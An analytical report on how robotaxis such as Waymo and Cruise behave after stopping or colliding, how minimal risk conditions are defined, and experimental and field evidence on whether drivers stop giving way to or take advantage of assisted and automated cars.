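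Waymo's support staff and state roadside workers then mostly disputed who could move the car. The support staff wanted the Highway Patrol to drive it. The roadside workers replied that officers would not come for that, and that roadside workers could not legally drive it. Waymo refused to let the passenger drive, and its technician would not go near the car. The car blocked the ramp for 45 minutes, and several cars swerved around it before a tow truck took it away. Nobody was hurt. Waymo said the event "did not meet our standard for operational excellence".

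### Why a single rule does not work

A rule to stop when unsure would have kept the Cruise car from dragging the pedestrian in San Francisco, but stopping was the problem on US 101 and in Miami. A rule to clear the road would have helped there, but the Cruise car was attempting something close to that when it dragged the pedestrian.

A Waymo recall in December 2025 is further evidence against clearing the road as a general rule. Waymo had programmed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After a software change that August, some cars stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing, calculated that they might be blocking it, and drove on while children could still have been crossing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 12 citations and no collisions. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and the new software no longer prioritizes getting out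 of a school bus's way over staying stopped for it.

Whether a stopped car should stay or move depends on the risk that moving will hurt someone underneath it and the risk that staying will cause another crash. Both risks vary enormously from place to place. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this. A car that has just hit something on a quiet street may have a 1 in 10 chance of having a person underneath it and a 1 in 100,000 chance per minute of causing another crash by staying there. Waiting ten minutes then carries a risk of 1 in 10,000, a thousand times less than moving without checking. A car that has touched nothing and is blocking a freeway may have a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of having a person underneath it and a 1 in 1,000 chance per minute of causing a crash. Even one minute of waiting there is a thousand times riskier than moving, leaving aside the danger of rejoining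 traffic.

A short wait also gives people time to look. Koopman recommends that after a collision, a robotaxi stay where it is, even if it blocks the road, until it has remote assistance and the position of every vulnerable person nearby is clear. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal crash investigators, describes a similar response in Santa Monica in January 2026. After a Waymo hit a child near a school, the car stopped in its lane, and a remote worker called 911 and later directed the car to the curb. In Scottsdale, however, an eight-minute wait prolonged the harm.

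Waiting also works only if everyone else can get around a stationary car. In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) use public reports of robotaxi incidents to argue against assuming this. In Austin, one robotaxi stopped in the road near a fatal shooting and obstructed an ambulance. They want automated vehicles to understand gestures and spoken instructions from police and firefighters. That would help when one of them is beside the car, as in Austin, but it would not have helped on US 101, where no officer was present and the pickup crashed within minutes.

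### A floor for the minimal risk condition

An automated vehicle that cannot go on is meant to reach a state called a minimal risk condition. The term comes from J3016, the SAE standard that defines the six levels of automation. Koopman points out that, despite the name, the risk does not have to be the lowest possible, or even low. The standard requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash.

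Cruise counted two different responses as ways of reaching a minimal risk condition, depending on how serious the fault was. With a moderate fault, the car was supposed to pull over to a safe place at the side of the road. If it lost its main driving system altogether, it was supposed to stop in its lane.

Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, argues that the definition needs a minimum standard that a stop must meet to count. He wrote this after Waymo cars stopped in intersections during a power outage in San Francisco, but he had been making this argument for four years. His test is what a human driver would do. If a vehicle waiting for remote assistance pauses in an active lane where a human would not, he thinks it should arguably be classified as Level 3, not Level 4. A Level 4 vehicle is supposed to deal with its own failures, and without a minimum standard, almost any car that can brake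 to a halt could be said to have done so.

A practical objection predates Smith's post. In *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium preferred parking but held that stopping in the lane is sometimes appropriate or the only option. A car whose steering has failed, for example, can't reach the curb. Smith's test can allow for this, since a human driver in that situation would also stop in the lane. The test would still rule out the stops on US 101 and in Miami, where a human would have kept going.

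However, a floor based only on location could make another case like Cruise's more likely, because Cruise designed its pullover maneuver to get cars out of active traffic, which is what such a floor would encourage. The floor would need a second condition, such as Koopman's, that the vehicle not move until it is clear where people are. One could argue that the floor belongs in a safety regulation instead, because J3016 classifies systems and states that it is not meant for judging whether they are safe.

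Smith reports that the term "minimal risk condition" may soon become "mitigated risk condition", a change he regrets. "Mitigated" suggests only that the risk is lower than it was. In March 2026, the NTSB was still citing the April 2021 edition of the standard.

Rules for what happens after the stop are even less developed. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, reviewed European regulations and the main technical standards and found few details on how a stopped vehicle should leave a minimal risk condition. The EU lets a fully automated vehicle move again only after it or a human operator confirms that the cause of the stop is gone. The rules give no procedure for cases where the cause can't be removed on the spot. The Miami car would also have been stuck under the EU rule, because its location caused the stop, and only moving it could remove that cause. Swiss law allows only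 a driver physically at the vehicle to move it if the software can't, which at least settles the question that Waymo and the Florida roadside workers argued over.

### Did the Cruise crash make later cars reluctant to move?

Understanding AI conjectures that Waymo's engineers probably studied the Cruise crash and may have made their cars more cautious about moving after a collision. Cruise did change its own cars this way, through a recall that updated their software to stay put in such a case. For Waymo, the evidence is only circumstantial. The Santa Monica car waited for instructions and the Scottsdale car did not move at all, which fits the conjecture, but Waymo's cars may have behaved that way before 2023 too.

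Other incidents don't fit a general reluctance to move. The cars on US 101 and in Miami stopped without hitting anything, so a lesson about moving after a collision would not explain those stops. The cars in the school bus recall moved too readily, two years after the Cruise crash.

Koopman offers another conjecture, about an influence in the opposite direction. Before October 2023, Cruise had faced heavy criticism for robotaxis that stopped and blocked streets, and he thinks the criticism may have encouraged its engineers to get cars out of the way quickly after a crash.

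Researchers could test the idea about Waymo by comparing how long its cars stood still following collisions before and after October 2023. They would need those times, which Waymo's crash narratives do not always include. The Scottsdale narrative, for example, omits how long the car stood on the passenger's foot.

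## A repeated game of chicken with driver assistance

In the repeated game of chicken, turn-taking is stable because a driver who goes straight out of turn causes a crash. Driver assistance that prevents the crash also weakens this reason to give way. *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023) studied what happens to turn-taking when people drive with such assistance.

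### Three hundred drivers and two toy cars

The researchers recruited 300 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and put them in 150 pairs. From home, each person used a web browser to drive a robotic car about 65 millimeters long, watching the view from its camera. The two cars drove toward each other from opposite ends of a single road. Drivers could speed up, slow down, leave the road or return to it. A car that left the road lost 75 percent of its speed.

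Each pair drove ten rounds together. The bonus for a round started at $1.50 and shrank by five cents a second, reaching zero after 30 seconds. A driver who crashed also got nothing.

In the main experiment, 240 people drove under one of four arrangements. Manual drivers got only a warning when the other car came close. Automatic braking stopped the car once, at a fixed distance, and then left the driver in control. Automatic steering made the two cars swerve off the road in opposite directions at the last moment. In the combined arrangement, the car stopped once and then, if it kept approaching the other car, slowed sharply and swerved.

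Both drivers in a pair had the same equipment and knew it. Half the pairs could also send two fixed messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!", which worked only when the sender's car was in the other driver's view. This made eight combinations, with 15 pairs in each.

### Giving way and taking turns

The table shows how often only one driver gave way, how often this was part of a turn-taking pattern, and how often drivers who could send a message did so.

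| | One driver gave way (no messages) | Turn-taking (no messages) | Turn-taking (messages) | Drivers sending a message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 34.6% | 5.3% | 24.7% | 42.3% |
| Automatic braking | 48.6% | 7.3% | 32.0% | 27.7% |
| Automatic steering | 4.7% | 0% | 0% | 15.3% |
| Both | Similar to braking | 5.3% | 5.3% | 17.7% |

Manual drivers without messages crashed in 10.7 percent of rounds. In about 55 percent, both drivers left the road, although only one needed to swerve to avoid a crash.

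Automatic braking made people more likely to give way, probably because the stop gave them time to work out what the other driver meant to do. It did not significantly reduce crashes, perhaps because a car that had stopped once could still drive on and hit the other car.

Automatic steering made crashes much rarer, but people almost stopped giving way. They also drove faster. Without messages, they had not swerved before the warning in 97 percent of cases. In 88 percent, they let the car swerve for them. The few remaining crashes happened when a driver hit the other car from the side.

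Shirado and colleagues found that the first concession in a turn-taking pattern was more likely when a driver swerved slowly and early, and that messages made the other driver more likely to return the concession. Automatic steering interfered with both. The cars approached so fast that a driver who moved aside often did so too late for the other driver to benefit, and a message reached the other driver only 5.3 percent of the time.

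These percentages come from small groups. A pair that took turns in all ten rounds would add 6.7 percentage points to its group's rate, so as few as four pairs could account for the 24.7 percent among manual drivers with messages, and one pair could account for the 5.3 percent among those without. The benefit of messages could therefore be much larger or smaller than it appears. The absence of turn-taking under automatic steering is more certain because it held for 30 pairs over 300 rounds.

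Manual drivers without messages also took turns less often than participants in some other experiments. In *Human and macaque pairs employ different coordination strategies*, most human pairs learned to take turns when they sat face to face and could see each other's choices. The toy-car drivers took turns so rarely without messages that driver assistance had little room to reduce the rate.

### Why going straight always pays

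The payoffs explain much of this. Call the benefit of driving the whole road without obstruction *b*, the cost of swerving by hand *c*, and the cost of an automatic swerve *c\**. Automatic steering changes only the result when both drivers go straight, which was 0 and is now *b* − *c\**. With a benefit of 10, a manual cost of 4 and an automatic cost of 3, the table becomes:

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
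|---|---|---|
| You swerve | 6, 6 | 6, 10 |
| You go straight | 10, 6 | 7, 7 |

Swerving gets you 6 whatever the other driver does. Going straight gets you 10 if the other driver swerves and 7 if they also go straight. Going straight is always better, so the only equilibrium is now for both drivers to go straight and get 7 each. They would still do better by taking turns to swerve, which gives each an average of 8, as before.

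Shirado and colleagues say that automatic steering turns chicken into a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do worse when neither cooperates than when both do. Their payoff table does not fit this description. They count swerving as cooperation, but the drivers get 6 each if both swerve and 7 each if both go straight. Other values would not fix this as long as the automatic swerve costs no more than the manual one, because the payoff when both go straight, *b* − *c\**, would still be at least as high as the payoff when both swerve, *b* − *c*. In the lecture slides *AI-Powered Individualism and Relational AI* (Shirado, 2025), the automatic cost is strictly lower, so the drivers do strictly better when both go straight than when both swerve.

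There is still a dilemma, but it is between going straight every time and taking turns. A closer match is the game in *It's My Turn . . . Please, After You* (Kaplan and Ruffle, 2004), in which two players each choose whether to enter or stay out. Entering is the only equilibrium in a single round, but it harms the other player so much that the pair does best when only one enters. If the game is repeated, they can cooperate by taking turns or by entering only when it is worth a lot to them. *Which way to cooperate*, a later version of the study, found that cooperative players alternated when the stakes were similar from round to round. When the stakes varied widely, they entered only when they had much to gain. On a road, this second strategy would mean giving way to someone in more of a hurry.

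Turn-taking is better than always going straight only if the penalty for an automatic swerve, *c\**, is more than half the penalty for a manual one, *c*. Turn-takers average *b* − *c*/2, while drivers who always go straight get *b* − *c\**. If the manual penalty is 4, the automatic penalty has to be more than 2 for turn-taking to be better. If it is only 1, drivers who always go straight get 9 each and turn-takers get 8.

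Automatic steering makes turn-taking harder to sustain, even when turn-taking is better. A driver who goes straight out of turn now gets 7 instead of 0, which is more than the 6 from swerving. The only remaining deterrent is that the other driver may stop giving way in later rounds.

Suppose the other driver would never give way again, and that after each round there is a probability *δ* of another. Over two rounds, a driver who gives way now and goes first next time has an expected payoff of 6 + 10*δ*. A driver who goes straight now and then meets another who also goes straight has an expected payoff of 7 + 7*δ*. Giving way is at least as good if *δ* is 1/3 or more, and because the two-round pattern repeats, this is also true for longer sequences. In general, *δ* has to be at least (*c* − *c\**) / *c\**.

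Turn-taking is also hard to sustain if both drivers know which round is the last. Neither has a selfish reason to give way in that round, so neither can expect the other to return a concession made in the round before. The same argument applies to every earlier round, back to the first. This doesn't happen in ordinary chicken, because swerving is the best response to a driver who is going straight, even in the last round.

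### Restoring the incentive to give way

Shirado and colleagues included the combination of braking and steering to find out whether the payoffs were the whole explanation. They made the automatic swerve cost more than the manual one. If the automatic swerve costs 5, for example, two drivers who both go straight get 5 each. A driver who expects the other to go straight does better by swerving, which yields 6. The game is chicken again, and turn-taking yields 8, compared with 5 when both go straight.

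People did give way again, about as often as with automatic braking when neither group had messages. But turn-taking stayed at 5.3 percent even with messages, compared with 24.7 percent among manual drivers with messages. Shirado and colleagues suggest that drivers who cannot crash head-on no longer feel they share a problem with the other driver.

They also considered whether steering by hand took so much effort that the automatic swerve was the better option, but they think it didn't, because people in this group often gave way by hand. However, the penalty for breaking the pattern was smaller than in manual driving. With an automatic cost of 5, a driver who goes straight out of turn gets 5 instead of 6, a loss of 1, whereas a manual driver loses 6. A weaker penalty could make turn-taking rarer even if people still saw the problem as a shared one.

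### Faster cars and higher earnings

Drivers with automatic steering earned more than any other group, and even more than the drivers in other groups who took turns. They reached the goal 2.5 seconds sooner on average than manual drivers, which was worth 12.5 cents a round. Before the experiment, Shirado and colleagues had instead expected automatic steering to reduce the pairs' combined welfare by discouraging turn-taking.

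This could mean that the automatic swerve cost less than half as much as the manual one, in which case the pairs had nothing to gain from taking turns. The comparison doesn't prove this, because manual drivers also lost time slowing down to see what the other would do, and no pair with automatic steering took turns, so we can't know what such a pair would have earned.

Drivers who could send messages earned an average of 65.4 cents a round with automatic steering and 55.8 cents when driving manually. Shirado and colleagues call this difference a 14.7 percent surcharge that manual drivers paid for the opportunity to take turns, but the word is misleading because the researchers assigned the equipment at random and nobody chose to pay. Drivers did value courtesy, since they were more satisfied with the other driver when that driver gave way, regardless of how much they had earned.

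Shirado and colleagues also scored how selfishly each person drove by comparing the driver's own progress with the progress they allowed the other car. Purely self-interested driving rose from 13.6 percent in manual driving to 79.3 percent with automatic steering. Part of this increase comes from the scoring method, which gave drivers no credit for helping the other car when the swerve was automatic. A driver who stopped caring about the other driver would get the same score as one who trusted the system to protect them both.

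### After the assistance was switched off

The remaining 60 people drove five rounds with one system and five with the other, and all could send messages. When automatic steering came on after the fifth round, they quickly began to give way less often, drive faster and send fewer messages.

Switching the assistance off did not reverse these changes. The researchers told the drivers that it had ended, but the drivers did not give way significantly more often than would be expected if it had stayed on. Their speed, swerving and use of messages did not change significantly either. Shirado and colleagues conclude that the effect of the assistance persists and that recovery may take time and effort.

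Only 15 pairs went through this change, and they had five rounds to recover, so a modest recovery could easily have gone undetected. But drivers in the main experiment showed no sign of gradually changing their behavior over the ten rounds. New manual pairs apparently gave way at about their usual rate from early on, so five rounds should have been enough for the 15 pairs to start doing the same.

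A better test would compare these pairs with the first five rounds of pairs who had driven manually from the start. If both groups had messages and the previously assisted pairs gave way less, the earlier assistance would be the likely reason. It would take a much longer experiment to show whether the effect lasts for weeks, as a change in driving custom would.

### Physical cars and virtual cars

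*Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) compared the toy cars with virtual copies. The 240 participants, again in pairs, saw nearly the same view and used the same controls in both versions. They knew whether the cars were physical. Some pairs had automatic steering and some did not, and half of each group could send messages. The table shows the results for pairs without automatic steering.

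| | Crashes (no messages) | Crashes (messages) | Turn-taking (no messages) | Turn-taking (messages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual cars | 18.7% | 22.7% | 15.3% | 17.3% |
| Physical cars | 11.3% | 10.7% | 4.7% | 24.7% |

People crashed physical cars less often than virtual ones. Messages increased turn-taking a lot with physical cars but hardly at all with virtual ones, so an experiment using only virtual cars would have missed most of the benefit. Without messages, people took turns more often in the virtual version, so physical cars did not make people more cooperative in general.

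With automatic steering, nobody took turns in either version. The drivers' comments suggest why. One person with automatic steering wrote, "I wasn't really concerned about the other driver". A person driving a physical car without it wrote, "We took turns staying on the road."

The follow-up may not be fully independent of the original. Its results for physical cars are almost the same as those from 2023, and it cites a plan registered in 2022, the year the original experiments began. If it reused the earlier sessions, only the virtual half is new evidence. Its main statistical analysis also counts 1,200 rounds from 120 pairs as separate observations, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

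### How much applies to real roads

The two drivers always had the same assistance, but on a real road one car may have automatic steering while the other doesn't. Suppose only your car has it, the other driver knows this, and one car's swerve is enough to prevent a crash. If you both go straight, your car swerves automatically, so you get 7 and the other driver gets 10. Neither of you ever has a reason to swerve, so this happens every time, and the other driver benefits from your car's safety equipment.

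The pairs were also fixed, which gave people a reason to return a favor. *The Courtesy Game* (Heinrich, Meemann and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary study of a related game, found turn-taking only when people kept the same partner, and even then only in a few groups. For strangers on a busy road, the chance of another round is far below the 1/3 that the example requires. Drivers do give way to strangers, and Shirado and colleagues note that people can be generous toward a whole population or follow a local custom. Their experiment didn't test whether driver assistance weakens that kind of courtesy, and its results probably apply best to neighbors who often meet on the same narrow street.

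A crash in the experiment cost at most $1.50 and hurt nobody. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) suggests how much such low stakes can matter. In that study, 27 pedestrians each crossed 20 times in front of a real automated vehicle, which moved at no more than 0.2 meters per second and had a person on board who could stop it. A model based on chicken fitted the pedestrians' behavior best when a collision was treated as no worse for them than losing three seconds. Soni and Fox would expect a figure in the millions of seconds for real traffic.

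The paper suggests that the pedestrians may have been avoiding the discomfort of a close pass as well as a collision. But some were clearly relying on the safety measures. The person on board made three emergency stops, and the pedestrians involved said they had been testing the operator on purpose and would otherwise have been less aggressive.

When the stakes are higher, automatic steering has to be extremely reliable before it makes sense to depend on it. Suppose a crash has a payoff of minus 1,000 and the system fails once in 1,000 encounters. When both drivers go straight, each gets an average of 0.999 × 7 − 0.001 × 1,000, or about 5.99. That is slightly less than the 6 from swerving by hand, so the game is chicken again, though a driver who trusts the system too much might still go straight.

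In both of Shirado's experiments, people controlled both cars for most of each round, and either driver could decide to return a favor. Neither experiment included a fully automated vehicle. A robotaxi can take turns only if its software allows it, and people may feel less obliged to a machine. In *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks*, participants were less likely to help bots than to help other people, although they helped both more when doing so could improve their reputation. People may also become less willing to give way with experience, as participants did in driving simulations in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) after repeated encounters with an automated car.

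## Cautious cars, drivers who take advantage, and more assertive software

In the toy-car experiment, people stopped giving way once automatic steering protected them from a crash. A robotaxi that brakes for everyone may protect the people around it in a similar way. Drivers could learn that it always yields and start pushing in front of it, which would delay its passengers and the traffic behind. The company might respond by making the software more assertive, and drivers would then have to adjust again.

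This loop is plausible, but any step in it might not happen. People may not want to take advantage of a machine, or may not notice that they can. A company may also change its software for reasons unrelated to pushy drivers.

### When pushing in pays

The game of chicken gives a rough idea of how reliably a car has to yield before selfish drivers push in. In the earlier example, giving way was worth 6, and going first was worth 10 if the other driver yielded. If a crash is worth minus 1,000, going first is better than giving way, on average, only when the other driver yields more than 99.6 percent of the time, and few human drivers are that dependable.

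A driver who pushes in front of a robotaxi that brakes for anything in its path has little risk of a crash, so the worst likely result is a standoff in which both cars stop. If a standoff has a payoff of 4 for the driver, pushing in is the better choice unless the robotaxi fails to yield in more than two-thirds of encounters.

If these numbers are even roughly right, a slightly more assertive car would not discourage a selfish driver. There is also a limit to how assertive a car can be, because no company will let its cars hit someone rather than yield. A driver who knows this and refuses to stop will still get through.

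### Nine experiments with cooperative machines

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence that people will exploit a cooperative machine. In nine experiments, nearly 2,000 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk each played a game once for small sums of money, with either an anonymous human or an AI agent that imitated human choices.

In the Trust game, the first player can end the game at once, leaving each player with 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player can then give each player 70 points or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. In the Stag Hunt, cooperating is the best response to a partner who cooperates, but it is risky if the partner doesn't. In the Reciprocity game, which the researchers designed, one player takes a risk to help the other, who then chooses whether to return the favor. The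 table shows how often people cooperated.

| | With a human | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity, returning the favor | 43% | 22% |

People cooperated less with AI agents than with humans mainly when they could gain from it. Distrust does not explain the difference, because people expected AI agents to cooperate about as often as humans. A wish to beat the machine doesn't explain it either. In the Stag Hunt, where a player could beat a cooperative partner only by accepting a lower payoff, the difference in cooperation between humans and AI agents was small enough to be chance. In the Reciprocity game, people who exploited an AI agent felt less guilty than those who exploited a person.

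The result for chicken, the game most like a dispute over who goes first, is less certain. Karpus and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only lower cooperation with AI. With a two-sided test, a gap as large as theirs would appear by chance about 5 percent of the time. When they repeated the game with different descriptions of the AI agent, more people swerved. They attribute this partly to people exploiting the AI less and partly to greater caution during the COVID-19 pandemic.

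The much larger difference in the Trust game may be relevant to traffic. A driver who sees a robotaxi already slowing down is in the second player's position, because the robotaxi has committed itself and the driver can safely take the benefit.

Nobody lost a ride or arrived late because of these choices, but a robotaxi may be carrying a passenger who would be delayed. Karpus and colleagues introduce their study by asking whether a driver would let in a self-driving car with no passengers. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without passengers. Participants also played only once, so the results show that people were willing to exploit machines, but not how that willingness changes with experience.

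### Cars that always yield and cars that never do

Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, tested how people feel about different styles of yielding. Fifty New York drivers wore virtual reality headsets and each met an automated car at 12 intersections where both roads had yield signs. One version of the car responded as human drivers had in earlier recordings. A second was meant to always yield, and a third never yielded.

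The always-yielding car made drivers hesitate the most, although the difference was small. The never-yielding car caused the most stress, and 20 of the 50 drivers called it aggressive, but one said its firmness made it easy to know what to do. The human-like car caused the least stress and no more hesitation than the never-yielding one.

The always-yielding car crept toward the intersection at a slow, steady speed instead of stopping to wait, and one participant called this "pushy aggressive". A car that stopped well short of the intersection might have caused much less hesitation, so it would be a mistake to conclude that yielding itself confuses people.

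Yang and colleagues also reported only how the drivers felt, not who went first. The three versions looked identical and came in random order, so people had little chance to learn which one would yield. One participant, however, described learning something similar in San Francisco, where standoffs with Waymos had lasted up to 30 seconds. This driver usually tried to yield but would eventually go first.

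Ma and Zhang (2022) looked for exploitation more directly in *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*. They used a questionnaire to select 12 aggressive, 12 moderate and 12 defensive drivers, who watched recordings from a driving simulator. In the first set, the driver followed either a human-driven car or a cautious automated one that, for example, waited three seconds after a light turned green. Each recording in the second set stopped when the viewer had to make a decision, such as whether to turn left in front of an oncoming car or whether to brake for one pulling out.

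The odds that aggressive drivers made the pushier choice were 2.6 times as high with the automated car. The odds did not differ significantly for moderate or defensive drivers, and Ma and Zhang conclude that only aggressive drivers are more likely to take advantage of automated cars.

The data are too limited to support that conclusion. The three groups did not differ significantly in how they responded to automation, and there was no significant effect across all 36 drivers. Everyone might take advantage a little, or the result for aggressive drivers might be due to chance. The drivers also chose an answer on a screen, which is easier than turning across the path of a real car.

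Time pressure may matter as much as temperament. Ma and Zhang describe a simulator experiment by Trende and colleagues, who told people that automated cars drove defensively. People in a hurry then merged into smaller gaps in front of those cars than in front of human-driven ones. Without time pressure, the gaps did not differ significantly.

### Gaps and following distances on real roads

A Dutch field test, *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, found a similar effect outside the simulator. Eighteen people drove their own cars near a test car that looked either ordinary or automated, though a hidden human drove the "automated" version. People accepted significantly smaller gaps in front of the car when it looked automated and left less room after overtaking it.

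Since the test varied the car's appearance, these differences probably came from what people expected of an automated car. But the road was quiet, with about 30 vehicles an hour according to *Field test dataset on human driven vehicles' behaviour in mixed traffic* (2025), so the participants had little to gain by hurrying.

A much larger test in Maryland found no such effect. For *Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions*, Jenness, Benedick and colleagues (2026) made 48 freeway trips in a Cadillac, some with large "self-driving" signs and some without. About 30 percent of passing drivers stared at the labeled car for more than two seconds, compared with 3 percent for the unlabeled one. Drivers also took about a second longer to pass the labeled car, but they did not cut in or tailgate significantly more often.

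People tailgated the car less when the sign on its roof read "Automation ON" than when it read "Automation OFF", which looks more as if they were being cautious than taking advantage. However, Jenness and colleagues collected their data in 2019, when nobody was testing automated vehicles in Maryland, so drivers there had no experience of how such cars behave. The car also cruised in the right lane, which gave them little reason to cut in front of it.

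*Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar, 2025) analyzed 7,636 lane changes recorded by Waymo's cars in several American cities. A clustering algorithm divided the drivers into two groups. The "cooperative" drivers changed lanes more slowly and gently, and those already in the target lane braked more.

By their counts, people changed lanes cooperatively 61 percent of the time in front of a Waymo and 57 percent of the time in front of a human driver. When a Waymo changed lanes, the human driver behind it cooperated in 32 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent when a person changed lanes. If most drivers had learned to take advantage of Waymos, we would expect them to cooperate less with Waymos than with human drivers in both situations.

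But gentle driving and exploitation can look the same in these data. If a Waymo leaves a larger gap in front, another driver can take it without any abrupt movement. The driver behind a Waymo may brake because the Waymo moved over slowly, not out of courtesy. The raw percentages do not adjust for such differences. Chung and colleagues also warn that the recordings contain inaccuracies and that their paper is mainly about method.

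They also simulated repeated lane changes, with drivers tending to copy neighbors who did better. Cooperation increased over time whether automated cars made up 20, 50 or 80 percent of traffic, which seems to contradict the loop. However, each simulated driver either always cooperated or never did, whoever the other party was, so the model could not include drivers who are polite to people but push in front of robotaxis.

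Other research suggests that people may drive more steadily behind automated cars. Chung and colleagues describe a field experiment with nine drivers in which following an automated car could make traffic steadier and lower the crash risk. In another experiment, people drove differently behind an automated car only if they could recognize it. A comparison of recorded traffic found that people followed automated cars more closely than human-driven ones, but at less variable distances.

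Steadier following is a benefit, and it may not require drivers to adapt, since a car that drives smoothly is easier to follow smoothly. The shorter following distances are harder to interpret. They may reflect well-founded trust in a predictable car, but they also leave drivers less time to react if it brakes for no visible reason.

Many drivers may treat automated vehicles like any others. Researchers at TRL, a British transport laboratory, had people overtake and pull out of junctions in a simulation of London's Greenwich Peninsula. Most did not change their behavior when automated vehicles were around, according to Automotive Testing Technology International.

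### Waymo changes its driving style

Waymo has confirmed that it made its cars more assertive. In June 2025, its product director David Margines told the San Francisco Chronicle that engineers were testing more humanlike behavior. "Being an assertive driver means that you're more predictable," he said, according to SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025). He also said the changes had made the cars safer, but SFist had not seen the supporting data.

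Chris Ludwick, another product director, told the Wall Street Journal in December that Waymo wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive" (Bindley, 2025, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*). He said that this was necessary to expand in busy San Francisco, and that cars become disruptive when they are too passive. For example, a Waymo stuck behind a stopped delivery truck will now cross a double yellow line to get around it, as a human would. The cars also hesitate less and pass closer to obstacles, according to electrive's *Waymo's driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025).

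Some passengers were pleased. One woman told Bindley that she used to avoid taking a Waymo downtown because she had once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car, but she now found that Waymos drove at least as well as Uber drivers. Others complained. A man in a crosswalk was startled when a Waymo began accelerating as soon as he was no longer in front of it. A driver saw two Waymos changing lanes together in a tunnel where she had never seen anyone do so. A Los Angeles Times columnist called it "a real jerk move" when her Waymo nudged its way into bumper-to-bumper traffic.

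In September 2025, police in San Bruno watched a Waymo make an illegal U-turn. They could not write a ticket because there was no driver, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Can driverless cars get tickets?* (2025). Waymo said its software "is designed to respect the rules of the road". The U-turn may have been an ordinary mistake, since even cautious software can misread a sign.

Waymo's stated reasons for the changes don't include drivers who take advantage of its cars. It is Bindley, not Ludwick, who compares the cars to a nice guy who is tired of being used. Drivers who push in could be part of what makes a passive car disruptive, but so could double-parked trucks, whose drivers aren't exploiting anyone. Waymo might well have made the same changes even if nobody had taken advantage of its cars.

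The virtual reality study partly supports Margines, since people hesitated less when the car was decisive. But it also suggests that a car can be too assertive, because the one that never yielded caused the most stress. Waymo seems to be aiming for something closer to the human-like car, which avoided both problems.

People can still exploit the more assertive cars. SFist reports that in January 2026, a man in San Francisco stood in front of a Waymo and punched its windows for about six minutes while three passengers sat inside. The car drove off only when he had moved far enough away. A car that pushed past him might have run him over, so Waymo cannot easily fix this weakness by making its cars bolder.

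### A police traffic break on Interstate 280

On November 6, 2026, California Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 near San Francisco, holding back traffic while other officers cleared debris. A driverless Waymo came up to the stopped cars and tried to get around them. It edged toward an opening near the patrol cars and then paused, according to Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*. Several officers moved their cars to block it. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that the Waymo then stayed behind them.

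Five days later, California's motor vehicle department cited the incident in its freeway ban, along with three Waymos that had driven into a construction closure on US 101, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026).

The software may have failed to recognize a traffic break. Even a very timid driver who didn't realize that the police had closed the road might have tried to go around. The software's greater assertiveness could also be to blame, since a car that has learned to go around a stopped delivery truck might treat a row of patrol cars as another obstacle to get past.

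Waymo's recalls point more toward a failure of recognition. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the company filed two on November 19, covering closed freeway lanes and intersections where people direct traffic by hand. After an earlier series of construction-zone incidents in May, Waymo said its cars might have failed to recognize the zones or put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. Neither cause requires an assertive driving style, but these recalls concerned other kinds of incident, so they don't establish what happened on I-280.

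Past driving also doesn't show whether the more assertive style caused the attempt to pass. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in late 2025, after it had begun making its cars more assertive, so there is no long public record of the older style on freeways. Waymo could test this by running the recorded approach to the traffic break through an older version of its software. If that version also tried to pass, the change in style would be an unlikely cause.

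Whatever made the Waymo try to pass, the officers were able to stop it by driving into its path because it was too cautious to ram them. A driver who cuts in front of a robotaxi relies on the same caution.

### How people adjust to the new style

The man in the crosswalk had learned what to expect from the older, more cautious cars. Until people get used to the more assertive driving, some will step out or turn in front of a Waymo that they wrongly expect to wait.

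It is unknown how drivers will respond to the more assertive Waymos. They might push in less because the cars no longer yield so readily. They might also learn that an assertive Waymo still brakes when someone keeps coming, in which case only the more timid drivers would start giving way. If Waymo then made its cars even more assertive, drivers would adjust again.

No published study has measured this second adjustment, and the evidence on the first covers only brief encounters. Yang's sessions lasted about 50 minutes, and Ma and Zhang's lasted no more than an hour. The Waymo recordings that Chung and colleagues used are 20 seconds long and do not show whether a driver had met a Waymo before.

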